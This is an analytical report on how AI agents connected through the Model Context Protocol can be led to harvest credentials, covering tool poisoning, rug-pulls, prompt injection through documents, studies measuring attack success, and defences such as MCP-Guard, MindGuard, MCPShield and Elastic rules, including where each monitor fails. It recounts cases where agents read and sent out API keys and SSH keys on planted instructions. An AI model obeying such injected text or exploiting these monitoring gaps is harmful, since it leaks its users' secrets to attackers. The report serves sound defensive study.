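# Credential harvesting through AI agents: from listing the tools to reading SSH keys and environment secrets

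## Agents, their tools and the secrets they can reach

Credential harvesting means stealing passwords, API keys, access tokens and other secrets that grant access to a system, in order to use or sell them. An agent is a language model running in a program that lets it call tools (read a file, run a command, query a database) and act on the results. Developers now run agents on the machines that hold their credentials, and an agent that can read project files can usually read those credentials too. An attacker who commands or influences the agent can therefore collect them without installing any malware.

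*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026), a design for a monitoring system, sketches a credential theft that takes only four calls. The attacker lists the agent's tools, reads the environment variables, reads the SSH configuration and sends what they find to an outside address, without first making harmless calls to make the session look normal. Defenders have proposed stopping such thefts by checking individual calls, checking the order of calls, planting false credentials, or keeping the secrets out of the agent's reach. To evaluate these proposals, one needs to know how an agent's calls travel and which parts of them a monitor can see.

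### One tool call

A language model only produces text. When a task needs something from outside, the model writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the surrounding program carries the request out, and the response goes back into the text the model works from. A call that reads a project's readme file looks roughly like this, without the bookkeeping fields:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
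  "params": { "name": "read_file",
              "arguments": { "path": "README.md" } } }

{ "result": { "content": [ { "type": "text",
                             "text": "Invoice app: how to install" } ],
              "isError": false } }
```

The upper message is the request and the lower one is the response. A call that fetched a private key would have the same tool name and structure, and only the path and the returned text would differ. This is a large part of why monitoring is hard.

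The format comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's machine, as a file-reading server does, or remotely on a company's platform. The host creates a separate client component for each server to maintain the connection and pass messages over it.

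For most of the Model Context Protocol's history, clients and servers exchanged messages in a fixed order. The November 2025 revision of the specification required every connection to open with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with its version and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. The client then normally sent `tools/list`, and the server replied with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. After that, the client sent a `tools/call` message each time it used a tool.

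The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake, and every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can send a separate message to ask what a server supports, or it can start listing or calling tools right away. Anthropic was still rolling out support on the day of release, so defenders will probably see traffic both with and without the handshake for some time.

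Ordinary clients list tools when they connect. The host asks all its connected servers for their tools and merges the answers into one registry, which the model chooses from. Narayan and colleagues count `tools/list` calls among the signs of an attack's reconnaissance stage, and an attacker does need the list, but a detector that fired on listing alone would fire whenever a developer opened an editor. The July revision lets clients store a list for as long as the server permits, which should make routine listing rarer without making it suspicious.

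### Where the secrets lie

Programs need credentials while they run, and developers keep them where programs can easily find them. The most common place is in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. By default, a program passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so an agent launched from a developer's terminal inherits any database passwords and API keys in that terminal's environment. A `.env` file is a plain text file, usually in the project folder, that stores such values between runs. SSH private keys, which let their holder log in to remote machines without a password, are in the `.ssh` folder in the user's home directory. Cloud providers' command-line tools also keep credential files in well-known places, such as `.aws/credentials` for Amazon's.

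Agents have added new places where credentials are stored. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, found that most MCP servers take their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often filled from a configuration file that the host application manages. On macOS, every account on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs with the same permissions, so every account could also read any API key a user had pasted into the chat.

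Accounts of these attacks tend to treat SSH configuration files and SSH keys as the same thing. The configuration file lists remote machines, with the user name and the path to the key for each, but it contains no secret in the strict sense. The private key is the secret, and some owners encrypt it with a passphrase, which a thief would also need. An attacker who reads only the configuration learns which machines to target but still needs the key. In the ChainWatch scenario, the attacker is supposed to harvest SSH keys, but the call that the paper traces reads the configuration. A monitor that treats the two reads as equally serious will raise alarms over a file that many ordinary programs read.

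An agent can read these secrets because operating systems mostly grant file access by user account. A private key with correct permissions is closed to other accounts but open to its owner, and a program the owner starts, such as an agent, has the owner's access. The tighter permissions that Trail of Bits recommends as a stopgap would keep out other people on a shared machine, but not an agent running under the victim's own account. Tools on local servers have the same access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) advises clients to warn users that local servers run with the client's privileges, and it lists SSH keys among the sensitive locations. Remote servers instead run under a different account on a different machine and expose the secrets stored there.

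A sandbox, which is a set of operating system limits on what a program can access, can narrow what an agent can reach. Whether it protects credentials depends on its configuration. Anthropic says sandboxing prevents a hijacked Claude Code, its coding agent, from stealing SSH keys. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a third-party guide, the default settings leave the `.ssh` folder and the Amazon credential file readable and let commands inherit the full environment until the user configures credential protection separately.

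### Where an attacker can stand

In the simplest case, the attacker commands the agent directly. Someone with a stolen login can do this, and so can an insider. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, includes employees who misuse legitimate agents among the protocol's adversaries. An MCP server open to the internet without authentication is worse, because an outsider can connect their own client and call the tools with no model in between. People are looking for such servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports correctly formed MCP handshakes from 49 different addresses in 14 days of logs from one small web host. The host ran no MCP server, so the logs are not evidence of theft.

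An attacker without any access can use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, a support ticket or an issue in a public code repository. If the model follows the instructions as if they came from the user, the harvest happens inside a session that a legitimate user started, with that user's privileges and mixed in with that user's real work. The attacker may never see the responses unless a later call sends them out.

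Finally, an attacker can supply one of the tools. A malicious server can put instructions in the results it returns or in its tool descriptions. The latter method, called tool poisoning, works on many current models. The supplier can also wait and add the instructions later. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time without the victim doing anything, whereas changing a local server requires a package update that the user must install. Users can't rely on the marketplace to catch malicious servers, because Anthropic reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

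A malicious local server, however, can open the credential files itself without manipulating the model, because its code already runs on the victim's machine with the client's privileges. The MCP guidance also describes a harmful startup command hidden in a client's configuration, which runs before the agent calls any tool. In these cases, a monitor may find no suspicious tool call.

### Where a monitor can stand

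A monitor is a security system that observes an agent's calls or their effects and either raises an alarm or blocks the action. What it can catch depends mainly on where it is placed.

ChainWatch, a design not yet implemented as a running system, places the monitor in a proxy between the MCP client and its servers. The monitor would receive the name, arguments and response of every call that passes through the proxy, including the contents of any key returned. The user's request would not reach it, because Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation with the host as a design principle. The monitor could therefore detect that a file was read, but not whether the task required it. It would also miss calls to tools built into the host. Claude Code, for example, runs shell commands through its own tool, so harvesting credentials that way bypasses an MCP proxy.

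The July revision makes part of the proxy's job easier by putting the method and tool name in the headers of web requests, where network equipment can read them without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The file path, which distinguishes a readme from a private key, normally stays in the body. The revision also makes part of the job harder by removing the session identifier that grouped an agent's web requests to a server. A monitor that judges calls by their order must now work out which calls belong to the same session. It can use tracing identifiers, whose names the revision fixes, where the host sends them.

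The agent's own log is the most detailed record. It can hold, in order, the user's request, any planted text, and the calls to built-in and MCP tools. This gives a reader the best chance of telling whether the agent opened a `.env` file to fix a bug or to steal the secrets in it. But the log is usually stored on the same machine and under the same account as the agent, so whoever controls the agent may be able to alter it. Attackers can also steal credentials from a full record of conversations, as the Cursor and Windsurf logs show. The log also doesn't record what a malicious server does in its own code.

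The operating system can observe that code, since every program must go through it to open a file, start another program or reach the network. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox that relies on this, in which the operating system enforces limits on each shell command and every process the command starts. A monitor at this level would detect a private key being opened, whichever tool opened it. It would be less effective for environment variables, because a program reads its own variables without opening a file. It also would not show why a key was opened, and a developer's ordinary login to a remote machine opens the same key.

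The last monitor is the issuer of the credential, such as a cloud provider or a code-hosting service, or, for an SSH key, the remote machine that accepts it. The issuer cannot observe the theft, but it can record when the credential is used, from what source address, and what its user does. It can do this even after the secret has left the victim's network, when the other three monitors can no longer observe anything, and planted credentials depend on this. The issuer's records can be misleading, however. The MCP guidance warns that when a server merely forwards a client's token, the logs of the service receiving it may attribute the request to the wrong source.

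The protocol does not require anyone to keep these records. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says only that clients "should" log tool calls for audit, which in technical standards is a recommendation. Narayan and colleagues conclude that attacks spread over several calls leave no trace at the protocol level. That is true of the protocol itself, but many hosts keep logs anyway, so the evidence available to a defender depends on which host is in use and what its makers chose to record.

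### How to score a monitor

Tests of such monitors often use three measures. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

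A monitor can have a high AUROC and low precision. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions in a week, ten of them attacks, and its monitor catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor will also flag about 100 harmless sessions, so its precision is roughly 9%, and the security team will review about eleven alarms for each real attack. Its AUROC could still be above 0.99, because AUROC does not depend on how rare attacks are. In most organisations, attacks are probably much rarer than one session in a thousand.

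## How a harvest runs, call by call

### The four calls

Narayan and colleagues name the four calls in their credential theft but don't show the responses, so the responses described here are inferred from how such tools normally work. The first call lists the agent's tools and returns each tool's name, description and arguments, but no secrets. The attacker learns whether the agent can open files, print environment variables and reach the internet. A proxy would record one `tools/list` message, which looks the same as the one an ordinary client routinely sends.

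An attacker who types questions to the agent may leave even less evidence. The host has already put the tool descriptions in the model's context, so the model can describe its tools without sending a message to any server. The reconnaissance would then appear only in the conversation log.

The second call reads the environment variables and returns their names and values. A name such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` shows which service the value gives access to, so an attacker who can see this response may have working credentials after two calls. How many they get depends on which program carries out the call, because each program has its own environment. The call might return every variable set in the developer's terminal, or only the few that the host's configuration file passes to one server. A proxy would capture the secrets in the response, but very little of this call would be visible to a monitor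 in the operating system.

The attacker uses the third call to read the SSH configuration and learn where a stolen key would work. Getting the key itself would take a fifth call. Reading the configuration leaves clearer evidence than reading the environment, because the path appears in the request and the operating system can record that a program opened the file.

The fourth call posts the collected text to a webhook, a web address that accepts data from programs. This time the secrets are in the request, and the response is probably just a confirmation. The proxy can record the destination and the stolen text, and the operating system and the network can record the outgoing connection. The ChainWatch monitor would raise its most serious alarm here and block the call, which would stop an attacker who depends on the agent to send the data out. The block would come too late against someone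 who commands the agent and reads the responses directly, because they would have received the environment secrets two calls earlier.

### No time spent on trust

ChainWatch's general attack model includes a trust-building stage after reconnaissance, in which the attacker makes calls that touch nothing sensitive and stay within one server. Narayan and colleagues include this stage in the version of the credential theft that opens their paper, but they leave it out of the four-call scenario, where the attacker goes straight from listing the tools to reading the secrets.

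Another of their scenarios is a "rug-pull" against WhatsApp users. In a rug-pull, the supplier of a tool gets a harmless version approved and later replaces its definition. Invariant Labs first demonstrated this attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server of their own, which offered a tool for fetching a fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the researchers' server started, it supplied a new description with hidden instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages and attach the user's chat history. The client did not notify the user of the change. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent the history to the attacker through the WhatsApp server's own sending tool. A confirmation box appeared, but the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen text.

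Waiting gained the attacker an approval but no record of good behaviour, because the agent never had to call the fact tool before or after the change. Narayan and colleagues retell the attack as harmless calls to the fact tool followed by a call to a tool that redirects messages, but the original attack needed neither kind of call. So even their example of trust-building doesn't show harmless calls helping to hide harmful ones.

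Making harmless calls before the theft gains a credential thief little if no check keeps a history of earlier calls. If an attacker has the agent read twenty readme files before it reads the environment, a check that judges each call separately will treat the environment read at call 21 the same way as it would at call 2. Each extra call also gives the user another chance to look at the screen and the model another chance to refuse. In a session that the attacker has hijacked through prompt injection, the user's real work already supplies plenty of harmless calls.

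The extra calls don't give the agent more access, either. An agent running under a developer's account has that developer's file access from the first call.

Trust-building makes more sense when a person approves each call. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests get used to approving them without reading. A run of harmless requests could encourage that habit. But users may already have it, and the same researchers found that Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline made users scroll sideways to read the full arguments of a call. Harmless calls could also help an attacker if a monitor compared each session with past behaviour, because they would improve the record used for comparison.

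### What the attacker has to know beforehand

An attacker who takes over an unfamiliar agent has to find out what it can do, and the simplest way is to ask it. Supplying a poisoned tool often lets an attacker skip this step. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning", Invariant Labs connected the code editor Cursor to a server offering a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to first read two files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers, and the user's SSH private key.

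When the user asked for an addition, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the attacker's server in its call to the poisoned addition tool. It therefore made no separate call to an outside address. It made no reconnaissance call either, because the attacker had guessed the file paths, which are the same on most developers' machines. Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call but did not show the key in the confirmation box.

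A supplier can also wait for secrets to appear in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes how a poisoned tool description can make the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase. The trigger could instead be text that looks like an API key. If the user has pasted a key into the chat, the agent doesn't need to open a credential file, and a monitor would see a single call with the conversation in its arguments.

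These attackers still need some knowledge of their target, but they can gather it where the victim's monitors can't observe them. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to help write poisoned descriptions for real servers, and gave the models the complete list of each server's tools. A criminal could get the same list by installing a public server on their own machine, so the first activity in the victim's records would be the theft.

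An attacker who can only plant text has a harder time. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server and instead sent the user a message, which the agent read when it listed the user's chats. The attack leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the message to the place where it would appear. They suspect that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. An attacker limited to planted text also has to know the application in advance or write instructions that make the agent explore it.

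### Where the four-call scenario comes from

Narayan and colleagues cite a single source for the scenario. Radosevich and Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Audit*, tested whether two models would use ordinary MCP tools against their own users. They ran Claude 3.7 in Claude Desktop with servers for handling files, posting to Slack and searching stored documents, along with a test server that could print environment variables. They ran Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B with the file server. The attacks aimed to plant malicious code, gain remote access and steal credentials.

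In two recorded sessions, the user asked Llama which directories it could access, then which files were in them, and then for any lines about OpenAI or Hugging Face in a file of tokens. Llama printed both API keys without raising a concern. In another session, the user said they wanted to steal information, and Llama refused. Its other recorded refusals also followed requests that stated a harmful purpose. The researchers point out that a real attacker would be unlikely to state one.

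Claude was more cautious but inconsistent. It refused some direct requests to install a backdoor or grant remote access and carried out others, sometimes after warning the user about the risk. Radosevich and Halloran conclude that a refusal in testing can give defenders a false sense of security, because a differently worded request may succeed. They report individual conversations rather than success rates, so their results show what these models could do but not how often they would.

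In a further experiment, the attacker's instructions reached the agent only through a document that the user had supposedly downloaded and added to a searchable collection. The user asked Claude to look up information about MCP in the collection and carry out any actions it found. Claude retrieved the document, printed the environment variables and found keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face. It then listed the Slack channels and tried to post the keys in one. That failed because Claude was not a member of the channel, so it looked up the users and sent the keys in a direct message. The user's permission to carry out whatever the search returned made the attack considerably easier.

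None of these sessions follows the order in the ChainWatch scenario. Llama's sessions begin with reconnaissance and end in theft, but the keys come from an ordinary file and nobody sends them anywhere. Claude reads the environment and sends the contents out, but it explores after finding the secrets, when it needs a way to deliver them. In the SSH attack, Claude adds the attacker's public key to the file of keys that the victim's machine accepts, which lets the attacker log in without stealing any key.

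The missing pieces are in another part of the paper, which presents an automated scanner for weaknesses in MCP servers. One of the scanner's agents fetches a server's list of tools. According to its report, an attacker could read the SSH configuration file that controls how a machine accepts logins, not the one that lists the user's remote machines. Printing environment variables is listed as a separate weakness.

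The four-call scenario therefore combines documented actions in an order that the cited paper doesn't document. Narayan and colleagues are right that the attacks involve no trust-building. The scenario is plausible, but it is an illustration rather than a recorded attack.

### How often tool poisoning works

In 2025, Wang and colleagues were the first to measure tool poisoning on a large scale. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool description. They tested 20 model configurations and counted an attack as successful when the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases.

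These are not rates of credential theft, because about half the cases altered a call the user had asked for, such as by changing an email's recipient. The benchmark also recorded what the model tried to do without checking whether any data reached an attacker. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as history.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a newer paper for a security workshop in November 2026, tests for actual theft. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tests in late July, combining 18 models with 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools: 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and direct use of OpenAI's programming interface. With 45 attack scenarios for each combination, they planned 9,720 tests. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, to a malicious server,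 and to a folder containing a fake secret. The agent received a harmless request, and a separate server recorded whether anything reached the attacker's address.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 tests that produced a result. Shaikh and Montaruli count a test as a success if the agent made a call that carried the attacker's address or the secret, even if nothing reached that address. The attacker's address received a request in 742 tests (about 8%) and the secret in 255 (2.8%).

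The 2.8% figure is probably too low as an estimate of theft. In 1,067 of the successful tests, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a canned reply without contacting the recording server. In a real attack, the malicious server would belong to the attacker, who would already have whatever the call contained. But in 290 of the successes, the agent only read the planted file, which isn't theft until someone receives the contents. The true rate for these tests is between 2.8% and 22.9%.

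The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework:

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests with a result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
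| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Attacks succeeded between 23% and 27% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the frameworks' code and found that none deliberately checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The success rate was only 16.6% in Pydantic AI, largely because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. It was only 4.6% in AG2 because AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call.

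Huang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the client matters more than the model. They tested seven finished applications, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, and found that five did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model. But they used the same model in six of the seven, so their tests could show that clients differ, not that clients matter more than models. Finished applications can also have confirmation boxes and other protections that a bare framework lacks. The two sets of results are compatible if a user's safety depends on both the client and the model.

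The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but they apply to a fixed set of attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios from published techniques and used the same ones on every model, and they acknowledge that a model's training may have included similar attacks. Each test also involved a single user request. An attacker who keeps adjusting the description until it works on a particular model could do better. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the instructions as a prompt injection but still followed them.

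The two studies used different models and attacks and counted success differently, so the fall from 36.5% to 22.9% doesn't measure the industry's progress over a year. Comparing Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 gives better evidence of improvement, because both faced the same scenarios.

A defender can inspect a poisoned description in advance because it arrives before the agent makes any call. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, and some of the attacks it missed were not in a description. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name.

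### Does reconnaissance come first or third?

Security researchers often divide attacks into an ordered series of stages, called a kill chain, because a defender who interrupts one stage may stop the rest. The six stages in ChainWatch's kill chain are reconnaissance, trust building, injection of instructions, escalation to sensitive actions, lateral movement to other servers or agents, and exfiltration. Narayan and colleagues adapted it from a seven-stage version by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026). *The Promptware Kill Chain* puts reconnaissance third, after the attacker has gotten instructions into the model's context and jailbroken the model, or gotten it past its safety training. The instructions then have the model examine its surroundings. The later stages are persistence across sessions, remote control, lateral movement and the final harmful action.

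The two orders mostly reflect different attackers. Brodt and colleagues write about planted text that behaves like malware. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may not know which agent will read them, so exploration can only begin once the agent has read the text. The attacker in the four-call scenario can already send the agent requests, so it makes sense to start by finding out what the agent can do.

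But the four-call attacker doesn't fit ChainWatch's own assumptions very well. The paper assumes an adversary who controls MCP servers, and it treats the host and client as trusted. In the protocol, however, the client sends the `tools/list` message and the server answers it. To see the agent's other tools, the operator of a malicious server would have to plant instructions that make the model reveal them. Reconnaissance would then come after injection, which is the order Brodt and colleagues give. The scenario makes more sense if the attacker is a dishonest insider or someone using a stolen login, but both would be on the side that ChainWatch trusts.

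Researchers disagree about whether attackers need reconnaissance. Narayan and colleagues write that attackers need to probe the available tools. Brodt and colleagues call reconnaissance "not a mandatory step", because an attacker who knows the target application can plan every action in advance. They examined 36 published attacks and incidents and marked reconnaissance in only one, a demonstration from August 2024. AgentFlayer, a five-stage attack that used a planted support ticket to steal credentials through Cursor, had no reconnaissance stage. The poisoned-tool experiments also support Brodt and colleagues. A monitor that examined file reads only after it detected suspicious probing would miss attacks that skip reconnaissance.

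Brodt and colleagues note that planted instructions can also succeed without jailbreaking if the requested action is one the model would take in ordinary work. Opening a `.env` file is ordinary work for a coding agent, so a harvest could consist of only two of their seven stages, getting the instructions in and taking the secrets.

Longer attacks become more common over time in their data, and 15 of the 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 cover at least four stages. Much of the added length comes from persistence and lateral movement, which let an attacker stay in a system or spread through it. A credential thief needs these less, because a stolen API key keeps working after the session ends, until it expires or someone revokes it.

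## The view that each call can be judged alone

A stolen key can still be used after the session ends, so the best time to stop a harvest is before the agent receives the secret. This is the main argument for per-call inspection, which judges each tool call without regard to the calls before it. An agent almost never needs the text of an SSH private key, because the SSH program reads the key itself when it logs in to a remote machine. A request to read the key is therefore suspicious at any point in a session, and a check between the agent and its tools can refuse it.

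Per-call inspection is also simpler to run. The monitor keeps no session history and doesn't have to work out which calls belong together.

Narayan and colleagues name three existing defences, MCP-Guard, MindGuard and MCPShield, and argue that their four-call credential theft would pass per-call inspection. They didn't test the theft against any of them. Judging by its published design, MCP-Guard would probably stop the third call.

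### Pattern rules, a classifier and a language model

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that checks MCP traffic in three stages. The first stage, which takes about two milliseconds, searches the text for known patterns. One of its seven detectors looks for sensitive file paths, including `.ssh/` and `.env`. If a pattern indicates a high risk, the proxy rejects the request without running the later stages.

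Text that passes goes to a classifier, a small neural network that the researchers trained on examples of attacks. In the third stage, a language model answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it answers "unsure", the proxy relies on the classifier's score.

Each added stage caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. The pattern rules alone had a precision of 97.7% but caught only 38.9% of attacks. Xing and colleagues had started with broader keywords, which missed few attacks but flagged many harmless samples. They narrowed the keywords because a match at this stage means immediate rejection. Adding the classifier raised the share of attacks caught to 94.0%, with a precision of 96.0%. Adding the language model raised the share to 98.5%, averaged over eight models, but lowered precision to 81.8%. The researchers present the language model as a way to reduce false alarms, yet precision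 fell with all eight models. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless samples, judging from the reported figures.

Those harmless samples were tool descriptions, not calls from working sessions. The file-path detector scored 100% on its part of the test, but a calendar tool's description would not normally mention an SSH folder. A developer's session might well mention a `.env` file. The published pattern would also match `.env.example`, the usual name for a template that developers share with no secrets in it. The test therefore shows that MCP-Guard can recognise attack text, but it gives little evidence of how often the proxy would interrupt ordinary work.

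### Which text caused the call

MindGuard asks why the model made a call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, use the model's attention scores, which are internal numbers that indicate how much weight the model gives to each part of its input as it writes. (Wang also led the MCPTox study of poisoned tools.)

In their example, a user asks the agent to create a directory. A poisoned tool description says that the agent must first read an SSH file, so the model calls a legitimate file-reading tool. A proxy would detect only a normal tool opening a file. MindGuard would find that the description of a tool the model never called had strongly influenced the decision.

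MindGuard first filters out words that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then adds up the squared attention scores linking the call to the user's request, and does the same for each tool description. For every tool the model did not call, it divides that tool's total by the combined total for the user's request and the called tool. If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the tool responsible.

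On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1% of hijacked calls but also flagged 13.1% of harmless calls made while a poisoned description was present and 1.5% of those made without one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered the three figures to 91.2%, 0.9% and zero. The zero comes from 479 harmless calls, so the true rate could still be around 0.6%, which would mean many false alarms at a company whose agents make thousands of calls a day.

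Few defenders can use MindGuard, because it needs access to the model's internals. The model's provider has that access, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a company that rents a commercial model does not. MindGuard also detects only poisoned tool descriptions, so it would not respond to instructions planted in a web page or document. If an attacker types the requests, the calls follow from what looks like the user's own instructions, and MindGuard has nothing unusual to detect. Wang and colleagues leave attacks spread over several turns to future work, and they acknowledge that attention does not strictly measure cause.

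### A history for each server

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges servers across multiple calls, so it hardly counts as per-call inspection. Before an agent uses a server, the system sends the server mock requests containing no real user data. A language model judges whether each result fits the tool's description, and the system rejects the server if too many do not. Once the server is in use, the system confines its effects to an isolated environment, records its behaviour, and periodically reviews the records for signs of change.

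Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with 76 malicious servers and six models. It raised the average share of attacks that agents resisted from 10.05% to 95.30%. Unprotected agents resisted none of the rug-pulls, while agents with MCPShield resisted between 78.5% and 97.5% of them, depending on the model.

Narayan and colleagues say in their abstract that existing defences evaluate each call in isolation, but they later describe MCPShield as reasoning over past records, so "per-server" would be a fairer label for it. Their broader criticism still applies. MCPShield looks for servers that don't behave as described, so it has nothing to detect when an attacker reads secrets through tools that work as described.

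### Rules on the user's machine

Elastic sells endpoint security software, which monitors files and programs on the machine itself. The company publishes its detection rules, and one of them, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025, updated September 2026), fires when an AI tool opens a file on a list that covers cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser password databases. The list also includes `known_hosts`, an SSH file that records which machines a user has connected to and contains no passwords or private keys. Elastic makes an exception when Claude's Windows application opens one of its own settings files.

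The rule has a large gap on Linux, where Elastic says it receives only file creation events, so an agent that reads an existing private key would not trigger it. Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* fills part of the gap by using Linux's audit log, and it covers credential files for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. It looks for suspicious processes in general, not specifically for AI agents.

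Elastic's rule *Attempted Private Key Access* (2023) fires on Windows when a program starts with a key file named in its arguments. Elastic rates it low severity, with a risk score of 21 out of 100. Another Elastic rule (2026) takes alerts that Elastic's software has already raised and gives them a score of 99 if the process responsible, or the process that started it, is an AI coding tool. Elastic evidently considers the identity of the program important, and a private key opened by an unspecified program a weak signal.

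These rules raise alerts but do not block access. The 2024 edition of Elastic's private-key rule searched the logs once an hour, so an alert could come long after a thief had received the key. The argument that a single check can keep the secret from leaving applies to a proxy but not to these rules.

### Inspecting the code before installation

A malicious local server can steal credentials without any suspicious tool call, so the obvious remedy is to inspect its code before installing it. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing scanners do this. They used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 harmful behaviours, and hid similar code in 5,727 real tools. For comparison, they ran the scanners on 4,846 other real tools, drawn from 1,147 code repositories, and treated these tools as harmless.

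One of the behaviours was credential harvesting, which Hu and colleagues defined as searching for `.env` files and reading them. The table shows the share of harvesting tools that each scanner missed. The last column combines the false alarm rates they report for different types of tool.

| Scanner | Missed, standalone tools | Missed, hidden in real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
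| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 61% | 17% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 97% | 90% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 84% | 71% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 51% | 67% | 38% |
| Bandit | 11% | 5% | 63% |
| All six combined | 8% | 4% | 66% |

Bandit, which looks for insecure Python code, appears to do best, but it flags most harmless repositories too. Much of its success with hidden code probably comes from flagging tools it would have flagged anyway. Hu and colleagues checked 200 of the supposed false alarms by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour. A company that rejected every repository flagged by the combined scanner would reject about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

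Cisco's scanner has the opposite problem. It missed 97 of the 100 standalone tools that read a `.env` file, but only seven of the 100 that sent a local file to an outside address. Missing the first kind is understandable, because many legitimate programs load their settings from a `.env` file.

Hu and colleagues' malicious tools are synthetic, so real criminals' code may be easier or harder to detect. The code can't be inspected at all when a tool runs on a remote server and its operator doesn't release it. Scanning the tool's description doesn't require the code, and Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, showed that a language model could pick out several poisoned examples with a single prompt. They call this method a demonstration and warn against using it in production.

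### Which of the four calls each check would stop

The answer depends on who directs the agent. The table compares an attacker who types the requests and uses tools that have not been tampered with to one who controls the agent through a poisoned tool description. Its entries are inferred from the published designs because nobody has reported running the four calls against these defences.

| Check | Attacker types the requests | Poisoned description directs the agent |
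|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard | Call 3, the SSH configuration read | Probably the description itself, before any call |
| MindGuard | None | Call 2, the environment read |
| MCPShield | None | Probably rejects the server before use |
| Elastic's file rule | None, but an alert if the attacker goes on to read the key | The same |
| Code inspection | None | None, unless the scanner also reads descriptions |

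No check would stop the first call, and none should, because every ordinary client lists its tools.

The second call, a request for environment variables, is the hardest to judge. It needn't name a file, so MCP-Guard's path rules have nothing to match, and reading the variables doesn't trigger a rule about opening files. MCP-Guard's classifier or language model might still flag the call, but its published tests don't measure this.

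MCP-Guard's rule for `.ssh/` paths should match the third call if the path appears in the request. This contradicts Narayan and colleagues' claim that the whole sequence would pass. Blocking the call would protect the SSH key, which the attacker hasn't yet read. It could also protect the environment secrets if the attacker needs the agent to send them out.

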